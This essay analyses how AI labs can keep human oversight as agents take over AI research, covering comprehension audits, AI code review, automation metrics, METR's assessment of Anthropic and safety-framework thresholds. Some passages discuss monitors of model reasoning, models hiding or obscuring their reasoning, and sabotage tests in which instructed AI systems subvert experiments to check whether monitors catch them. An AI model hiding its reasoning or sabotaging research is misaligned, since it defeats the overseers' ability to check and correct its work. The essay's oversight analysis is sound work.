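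For software, Lin and colleagues would expect the supervisor to know what the code assumes, which conditions must always hold and how it can fail, but not to remember the syntax. An examiner could plant a bug and ask her to diagnose it without AI, or have her trace the causes of a past incident. If she has fallen below the minimum, she debugs by handing the problem back to an AI system, which sounds uncomfortably like the bad days the Anthropic employee described.

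Failing to understand the work differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. A sceptical supervisor may sense that something is wrong and still be unable to work out what. Understanding the work does not require keeping every manual skill, so a lab could meet this standard without making researchers write code by hand.

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight collapses abruptly once understanding drops too low. While the AI works well, it makes up for whatever the person no longer knows, so nothing looks wrong. When it fails, the person has to reconstruct everything at once. This explains well why the loss goes unnoticed, but they offer no measurements showing a sharp threshold, and supervisors might just as well get gradually slower and less accurate. Lin and colleagues also leave each field to decide the minimum level of understanding.

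Their rule is that when nobody can meet the minimum, the organisation should redesign the work, narrow the person's role or give the responsibility to someone who can exercise it. In a lab, that might mean giving agents smaller tasks. If the lab doesn't want to do that, it should at least stop describing the person who signs off on the work as its overseer.

### Letting AI review AI

Alternatively, AI systems could do the reading that people no longer have time for. They can read every change without getting tired, and they find mistakes that experts miss. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, which is a large gain for very little human time.

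It still leaves two thirds of those bugs. Suppose a company writes eight times as much code with the same number of bugs per line, and its people catch the same share of them as before. If the reviewer then stops a third of the bugs people miss, about 5.3 times as many bugs (8 × 2/3) will get through as before. Code with fewer bugs or a better reviewer would lower that number, and Anthropic expects Claude's code to be better than its engineers' within the year. But people would probably catch a smaller share of the bugs, because they would have less time for each line.

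Anthropic's test also used bugs that had already caused trouble, so it couldn't include any that nobody has noticed. Those bugs were in a consumer product, whereas a subtle flaw in training data might never cause an incident that anyone could trace. Anthropic also describes the faulty code as the work of its engineers, so the test doesn't show how well Claude finds faults in code that Claude wrote, when it may make the same mistakes in reviewing the code as in writing it.

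A reviewer could also find every bug without helping anyone understand the work. If an agent correctly implements the wrong experiment, the code has no bug, and noticing the mistake requires knowing what the experiment was supposed to establish.

Lermen points out that to rely on an AI overseer, people need to know that it is reliable and well aligned, and how to build such a system is one of the things alignment research aims to find out. Many proposals have one model monitor another's written reasoning, but models don't always write down the reasoning they use. Agents that do AI research might also adopt designs that reason in a form people can't read, because those designs are more efficient. Summaries don't solve this, because readers couldn't tell what had been left out. For a thousand people to follow Lermen's 10,000 agents, a model would have to condense about 10,000 pages into one.

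A lab can check part of this by planting faults and counting how many the reviewer catches. The result would apply only to faults similar to the planted ones, so people would need to understand the system well enough to choose which faults to plant.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether researchers understand the work they approve, with consequences if they don't. In a comprehension audit, the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to an independent examiner, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

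Each audit covers one "contribution", a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may involve hundreds of agent runs, but the people who directed the work and accepted the results answer for all of it. Their department proposes who should attend the audit. The auditors check the names against the project's history and can call in anyone else who played a significant part.

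The auditors should know the field as well as the people they examine, and ideally come from outside the company. They choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team's output tripling while its review comments dwindle. They prepare without telling the team and then give it short notice of a meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes.

In the meeting, contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail, and they follow up on anything that sounds rehearsed. They want to know what the team understood when it approved the work, so contributors must say if they learned something only afterwards.

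The required depth depends on the subject:

| Depth | Subjects | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design; how the implementation behaves; the research process | At least one person can answer each question thoroughly |
| Familiarity | Main findings; analysis of the results | At least one person has given each question proper consideration |
| Limited | The model's internals; root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry as a whole understands |

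A team passes if it shows acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examined, even with small gaps. It passes conditionally if it has a significant gap that is in something less critical or was left by a departed colleague, and it is given a deadline for closing that gap. Where people are still building on a departed colleague's work, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the team two months to understand an important system again. A team fails if it has one critical gap or a general lack of understanding in an important area.

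After a failure, the team has to stop developing the contribution, and the company has to pause the release of any system that depends on it, including for internal testing and other non-public uses. A named executive is responsible for fixing the problem, and work resumes once the auditors have verified the fix. If failures recur or affect critical systems, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything and the company withdraws the affected releases. Missing the meeting puts the contribution on hold in the same way until the meeting takes place.

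The team or its managers can appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal committee. The board may hear both sides or appoint new auditors, but it should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, since a second examination would give the team more time to study. Any restrictions stay in force during the appeal unless the team fixes the problem.

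Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the standard with two fictional cases, which Claude Fable generated and they edited. In one, a team has built software that trains many versions of a model and automatically passes the best to other teams. The team leader explains the design well. When the auditors ask what happens to a training run that stops early, he replies that the software leaves it out of the ranking. In fact, the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody in the room knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails the audit, although people had reviewed every pull request.

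In the other case, an engineer saw a test score jump by six points, ran the test again under different conditions and reported only the second result. She can list the likely causes and explain why she put off investigating them, but can't justify discarding the first result. The team passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because she understands the work even though her science was poor. Judging understanding separately from rigour gives staff less reason to hide their mistakes, but it also means that a lab could pass all its audits and still test its models badly.

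### How many audits a lab needs

If a fraction *p* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure follows from the same arithmetic as random checks of code changes. For that chance to be at least *q*, the lab needs

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≥ *q*

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the smallest sufficient number of audits, rounded up:

*n* = ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*)

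If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit and the lab wants a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, the number of audits required is *n* = ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) = 16.01. Sixteen audits give a 98.998% chance, so the lab needs 17, which give a 99.2% chance.

| Contributions that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
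| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |

The formula assumes that the auditors recognise every failure and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. If they recognised only half, a true failure rate of 25% would look like 12.5%, and the lab would need 35 audits. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 16% of contributions would fail, 17 audits would still all pass about one time in 20. Like sampled code checks, random audits are better at revealing a widespread problem than a single dangerous change, so auditors also have to follow up on the warning signs.

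### Objections to the audits

Teams might cram for an audit. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and Bodkin and colleagues also want audits to be blameless, with no effect on anyone's performance review, so that people have less reason to cheat. But a failure still blocks a release, so the team would badly want to pass. Cramming has some benefit, since a team that studies its own code for three days understands it better afterwards. But passing would then be weak evidence that the team understands the work nobody audited.

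Audits could also produce scapegoats. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they couldn't control. Collective responsibility, the ban on punishing participants and making an executive responsible for the remedy all protect against this. But people may feel less accountable if failing has no consequences for them, which could weaken one of the expected benefits of audits. Bodkin and colleagues hope that the prospect of an audit will make people check more carefully, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people did this when they felt accountable for their decisions. The protections still seem worthwhile, because managers largely decide how much work each researcher has to supervise.

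The audits themselves would take little time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits over three months would require about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from the lab, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. Researchers would need more time than that to understand their work well enough to pass. If they can now read only an eighth of it carefully, they may have to slow their agents down.

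This makes competition the most serious objection. A lab with strict audits would lose time to a rival with lenient ones, and might start asking easier questions or choosing friendlier auditors. Better audit design can reduce cramming and scapegoating, but it can't remove this pressure. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest answer would be rules that bind all competing labs.

In October 2026 they knew of no frontier lab whose published rules required staff to show an understanding of their work before it could continue. They propose a trial of the audits in which two auditors would grade each team separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. The trial wouldn't require the company to stop anything. No lab appears to have announced such a trial by early December.

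If the auditors found few gaps, the trial couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy. A lab could find out by secretly including a few people who took no part in the work they present and were only briefed on it for a short time. If these people pass, the questions are too easy.

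## Measuring how much research has been handed to AI

A comprehension audit shows whether a team understands one piece of its work, but not how much of the lab's research AI is doing or how much this speeds the research up. Some rules depend on those measurements. For example, a lab might promise to add safeguards once AI has doubled its pace of progress. The lab can't reliably keep that promise unless somebody can tell when the pace has doubled, and outsiders can't hold the lab to it unless they can check.

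### Why a large share can mean little progress

People often confuse three quantities. The share of work is how much of the research AI does. Researcher speed-up is how much faster people work with AI than without it. The speed-up of progress is how much faster the models improve. Anthropic's 80% for code and 26% for research are both shares of work, and neither measures how fast Claude is improving.

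Suppose AI writes 80% of a lab's code, ten times as fast as people could, and people write the rest at their old pace. A coding job that used to take 10 hours now takes 2.8 (two for the people and 0.8 for the AI). But by Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. If researchers used to spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week on code, they now finish the same week's work in about 31.4 hours, a speed-up of only 1.28 times.

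Progress speeds up even less, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A simple model from economics treats labour and computing as equally important (∝ means "is proportional to"):

*rate of discovery ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)*

With 28% more labour and the same chips, the lab finds better methods 13% faster. Models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. If better methods and more computing power each account for half of progress, and the supply of chips grows as before, the lab's models improve about 6% faster, even though AI writes four fifths of its code.

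The result depends mainly on the 28 hours a week that researchers spend on work other than coding. If AI also doubled the speed of that work, progress would be about 26% faster. A lab therefore learns more by asking how its researchers spend their time than by counting lines of code.

### Fourteen metrics

In March 2026 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The metrics track progress, how much of the research AI does, and the "oversight gap", which is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even if people supervise as carefully as ever, because faster agents produce more work that needs oversight. A lab can also have the staff and tools for good oversight and choose not to use them.

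| Metric | Share of work | Progress | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Yes | Yes | |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Yes | Yes | Need |
| Tests of whether monitors catch deliberate sabotage | | | Capacity |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | | | Need |
| Fall in the compute needed for a given score | Yes | Yes | |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Yes | Yes | Capacity |
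| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Yes | | Need, achieved |
| How researchers spend their time | Yes | | Achieved |
| Defects in AI-generated work | | | Need, achieved |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | | | Need |
| Number and performance of researchers | Yes | Yes | Capacity, achieved |
| How the lab divides its compute | Yes | | |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Yes | | |
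| Actions AI may take without approval | Yes | | Need |

The fall in compute needed to reach a given score is probably the best of these measures of progress. If a lab reaches last year's score with half the compute, its methods have become twice as efficient. This measure doesn't depend on how productive researchers feel and, unlike a rising benchmark score, it separates better methods from bigger budgets.

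The most direct measure of oversight is a retrospective count of defects. The lab re-examines code and analyses that AI produced, then compares the defect rate in work that people reviewed closely with the rate in work they barely looked at. To do this, it needs records of which work came from AI and how closely anyone checked it. Chan and colleagues consider this measure the most laborious of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies.

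A sabotage test is more artificial. A lab instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments in a sealed-off copy of the lab's research environment and counts how many attempts its monitors catch. This shows how well the monitors detect sabotage, but not whether an AI system would attempt it without instructions.

Any single metric can be misleading. Compute may take up more of a lab's spending because AI has replaced researchers, or because chips have become more expensive. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together, and would worry if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while the defects in its work increased. They accept that companies won't want to publish all of this data, so they suggest that governments collect some of it confidentially, perhaps reporting only industry totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide failing oversight at a single lab.

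### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

In September 2026 both companies published measurements of their own research. Anthropic reports the share of research that Claude leads, how well the company can oversee and intervene in what agents do on its systems, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow down together.

OpenAI focused on how its researchers use agents, how much code they contribute and how many experiments they run. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were then doing three days of work for every day its researchers did. By late November they were doing nearly six, which would be about six sevenths of the labour if an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's. OpenAI says that overall progress probably won't keep up with these metrics,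 because research has many possible bottlenecks.

A second set of measurements from OpenAI, published on 18 November, covers much more of Chan and colleagues' list. It includes the use of agents relative to the cost of human labour, how researchers spend their time, what they think of AI, and an index of the models' capabilities. It has no separate heading for oversight, though a breakdown of researchers' time could show how much they spend checking agents' work. Anthropic makes oversight one of its three main measurements, which is more useful for judging whether people are still in control.

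OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to share a more technical measure of progress, their models' pretraining loss. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses since GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's curve on 4 December, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. It is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Researchers often convert it to perplexity, e^loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as someone guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

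Pretraining loss is hard to change by tuning a model to popular benchmarks. But it doesn't reflect what the model later learns from reinforcement learning, including much of its ability to write code and solve science problems. A lab's progress could therefore speed up a great deal while its pretraining loss kept falling at the same rate as before.

Nobody outside the companies audits most of these figures. Tom's Hardware pointed this out about Anthropic's claims for Claude's coding, which appeared days after the company filed to go public. A company selling shares has a reason to make its AI look productive, but it also has a reason to play down the speed-up if a faster pace would oblige it to add safeguards. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly said in August that AI was making its research less than twice as fast, but a private version of its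 report called a higher figure plausible.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

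METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In its standard form:

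*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model doesn't have to take every test, because models and benchmarks share one scale. But a benchmark on which every model scores near 100% does little to show which is best, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests, and keeping up that supply is a problem. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

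Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the confidence interval understates the uncertainty.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would presumably make 1.9 an overestimate, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The estimate also depends on access to unreleased models. Adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

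### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies started relying on reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts at about that point, so Anthropic's recent acceleration is in addition to the earlier one.

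*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the new acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18, so AI would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast. That is a large effect, particularly since METR found that AI was mostly helping researchers and not yet replacing them.

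The public can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". The redacted material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

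Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right. He also notes that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't trying to confirm an existing belief. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both uncertain about them. Another expert might therefore read the same evidence differently, but no other outside expert can currently examine it. METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

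Most of the measured tasks also have clear answers, which suits models, so models may have improved less over the same year at messier work, such as deciding whether a surprising result matters.

### From faster progress back to faster researchers

Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reverses the earlier calculation and argues that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has read only the public version, with Anthropic's redactions.

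If training compute keeps growing as before, better methods have to supply all the extra progress needed to double the total. If methods used to supply half of the total, their contribution has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5, to raise the total from 1 to 2. Cotra allows a range of about two to three times. Since labour is only one input to finding better methods, she squares these figures, which gives a researcher speed-up of four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and the remaining ones take more work. She calls the estimate very uncertain.

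A tenfold speedup means researchers do ten days' work in one, which is far better than giving each of them nine assistants. By Amdahl's law, it also requires that no more than a tenth of the original work still goes at its old speed. That is hard to reconcile with people still setting priorities, interpreting ambiguous experiments and reviewing code, unless AI has also made those tasks much faster or people do less of them.

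Cotra's estimate may be too high because AI can save computing power as well as labour. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the best expert attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model. If a whole lab made the same saving, a labour speed-up of about fourfold, instead of ninefold, could make methods improve three times as fast (9 / 2.3 ≈ 3.9). Nobody has shown that the saving extends to a whole lab, but even a smaller one would lower the estimate.

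### Reported and measured productivity

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which Cotra says matches her estimate surprisingly well. Slightly different assumptions would have given her 4 or 20 times, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and previous research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

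Even an accurate survey would not show how much faster progress is. Staff had earlier reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes that estimate if "productivity" means something like doing the same work faster. Redwood guesses that a speed-up of about five times would be enough to double progress, and understands a model by forecasters at the AI Futures Project to require about eight times.

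These estimates are easier to compare with a rough formula in which progress speeds up by the researcher speed-up raised to some power, chosen so that each estimate gives a doubling where its source expects one:

| Conversion | Speed-up that doubles progress | Progress if researchers are 4 times as fast | Progress if they are 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on Mythos Preview | 40 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
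| Cotra | 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| AI Futures Project | 8 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

The same answer from staff can therefore mean that progress is 1.6 times as fast or almost three times as fast, depending on the conversion. A company that wanted its estimate to stay below two could report its survey honestly and still choose a conversion that gave the lower figure.

Experiments ought to be more reliable than surveys, but they have become difficult to run. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% between February and June 2025, but those tools are now long out of date. METR began a larger trial that August, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why its results are unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they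 were probably the ones who gained most from it. If half of all developers work three times as fast with AI and refuse to take part, while the rest work 1.2 times as fast and accept, the trial will measure only the 1.2-times speedup.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who volunteered. The hours recorded for each task meant little when a developer had several agents working at once.

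Self-reports probably exaggerate AI's effect on productivity, while the newer trial probably understates it. Counts of merged code also exaggerate it, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own. Measuring how much computing power a lab needs to reach a fixed score doesn't rely on self-reports, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from AI. A lab would still need trials, perhaps on whole projects, with some teams restricted to older models. It would be easier to recruit for these than for trials in which some people can't use AI at all.

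### Telling a plateau from a runaway

A doubling of the pace could be a one-time increase or the start of an acceleration that feeds on itself. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra warns that extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. There is reason to be cautious about that extrapolation, because the pace also nearly doubled in 2024, when automated research wasn't the apparent cause.

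The trend in progress alone will be slow to settle the matter. Suppose a lab now makes two years of the old progress per year. The table shows how much it would make from here if the pace changed smoothly in different ways:

| Pace from now on | Progress after 6 months | Progress after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 0.8 years | 1.4 years |
| Stays the same | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Doubles every year | 1.2 | 2.9 |
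| Doubles every three months | 2.2 | 10.8 |

METR's interval for the past year's progress runs from 1.5 to 2.8 years' worth at the old pace. With that much uncertainty, a full year of data would barely be enough to tell a pace that was halving from one that was doubling. A pace that doubled every three months would be obvious within six months, but by then the lab would be moving at eight times the old pace.

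Other measurements could show sooner whether progress is reaching a plateau. If the amount of agent work kept doubling while the pace of progress stayed flat, something would be holding the extra agents back, most likely a shortage of chips or people. Cotra's argument implies that researcher speed-up has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace, so if the speed-up stopped growing, that would also suggest a plateau.

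A lab can also track how its researchers spend their time. Near a plateau, they would spend an increasing share of the week on tasks that AI can't do, and other work would queue up behind those tasks. In a runaway, the queues would shrink without the lab hiring anyone, because AI had learned the remaining tasks. The queues would also shrink if people stopped checking the work, so the lab would have to compare them with the number of defects it found later.

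The clearest warning would come from comparing teams of AI agents working alone with teams that include people. As long as the mixed teams do better, people are contributing something the agents lack. If agents alone began to match them on open-ended projects as well as scored tasks, people would no longer limit the pace of research much. A lab could run this comparison every few months on a small share of its projects, which would tell it more about how much it depends on people than the share of code written by AI does.

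## Thresholds that oblige a lab to add safeguards or stop

If a lab runs that comparison and finds that its agents do just as well without people, it has to decide whether to carry on while it has a product schedule to meet and competitors close behind. Companies try to settle such questions in advance through safety frameworks, public policies that tie safeguards to levels of capability or risk.

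Safety frameworks rely on thresholds, and a threshold needs five parts: a quantity, a level, a test, an action and someone who decides. For example, a town on a river might evacuate its lowest streets when the gauge at the bridge reads four metres. The quantity is the height of the water, the level is four metres, the test is reading the gauge, the action is evacuation, and the mayor decides. The plan fails if the gauge sticks or if nobody has the authority to order an evacuation.

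The speed of AI research is hard to measure. The lab also sets the threshold itself, takes the measurement, decides what the result means and bears the burden of acting on it.

### What three companies have promised

The most detailed wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 8 July. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also do so if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has several conditions:

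- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress. It compares the rate both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or chips.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

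Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. A year at double the rate would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

The table compares this with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version).

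| Threshold | What reaches it | What the company has to do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models that could replace all its researchers, or a doubled pace of progress due largely to AI | Carry out its plans for security, logging, testing and reporting | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model that helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Meet a higher standard of security | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee can reverse them |
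| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | "Halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards | As above |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | A model whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Tighten security and make a case for safety before wide deployment, including inside the company | Internal governance bodies |
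| Google DeepMind, automation | A model that could do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at a similar cost | As above, with tighter security | As above |

OpenAI has probably passed its "High" level, because its researchers now each direct nearly six days of agent work per working day. Its "Critical" level is much further off than Anthropic's threshold, since it requires five times the old pace of progress rather than twice. A lab whose pace doubled every year would take about 16 months to go from twice the old pace to five times, but a lab whose pace doubled every three months would take only four. OpenAI also requires the faster pace to last for several months, which in the second case could take up most of the remaining warning time.

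Only OpenAI's "Critical" level plainly requires a company to stop. Anthropic used to promise something similar. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It now separates its own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. For example, it recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even its chief executive couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe.

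Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival, when a voluntary delay would probably be hardest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

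The company says it made the change because risk depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, but every competing company can make it about the others, and if they all do, no threshold will stop any of them.

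A company can also excuse itself without much difficulty. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses some of the directors, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on how dangerous other companies' models are. The board can rewrite the whole policy after consulting the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

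OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, though it says it would announce this publicly. None of the three frameworks requires the consent of anyone outside the company.

### How Anthropic came to cross its threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and criticised the staff survey behind it. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before it could automate all of it.

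METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. The conclusion was therefore probably right, but Anthropic's own test had done little to establish it. By May, Anthropic was also using Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that the review didn't cover.

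Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again in July. The July change addressed cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown with another cause. If a chip shortage halved a lab's pace and AI doubled it again, the lab would make only half as much progress without AI. But its actual pace would be the same as before the shortage, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold met. Anthropic wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a steady pace gives little reason to expect that.

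This makes sense for predicting a runaway, but it makes the threshold a poor guide to whether people are in control. A lab could hand almost all its research to agents that nobody understands without reaching the threshold by this route, as long as progress didn't speed up. It would reach the threshold by the other route only if its models could replace every researcher.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models the company had on 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's best task-based tests had become too easy to be informative. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

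According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed what METR calls the company's "early warning threshold". These judgements are compatible, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned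 towards thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold by July.

Anthropic had the same redaction rights over that review as over METR's assessment of its pace. It had more power over an earlier METR review of a different section, on misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

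On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate statement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had said in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

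Anthropic was right to act on what it expected. It had admitted in an earlier draft of the prospectus that it previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. Benchmark scores show how fast research was going when people and agents built the models, so a company that waits for them will always act late. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment.

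### Acting on an uncertain estimate

In Anthropic's example, the small difference between 1.97 and 2 is the difference between a 76-fold and an 81-fold gain in a year. No available measurement of research speed is that precise, so the decision to act depends on how sure the company has to be, and Anthropic's policy includes no figure for this.

Suppose the estimate is 1.97 and its error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is about as uncertain as METR's estimate from benchmark scores. The chance that the true figure is above 2 is then 46%. A company that acts only when its best estimate reaches 2 would do nothing. A company that acts when there is a 10% chance of being over the line would do so once its estimate reached

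2 − 1.28 × 0.3 = 1.62

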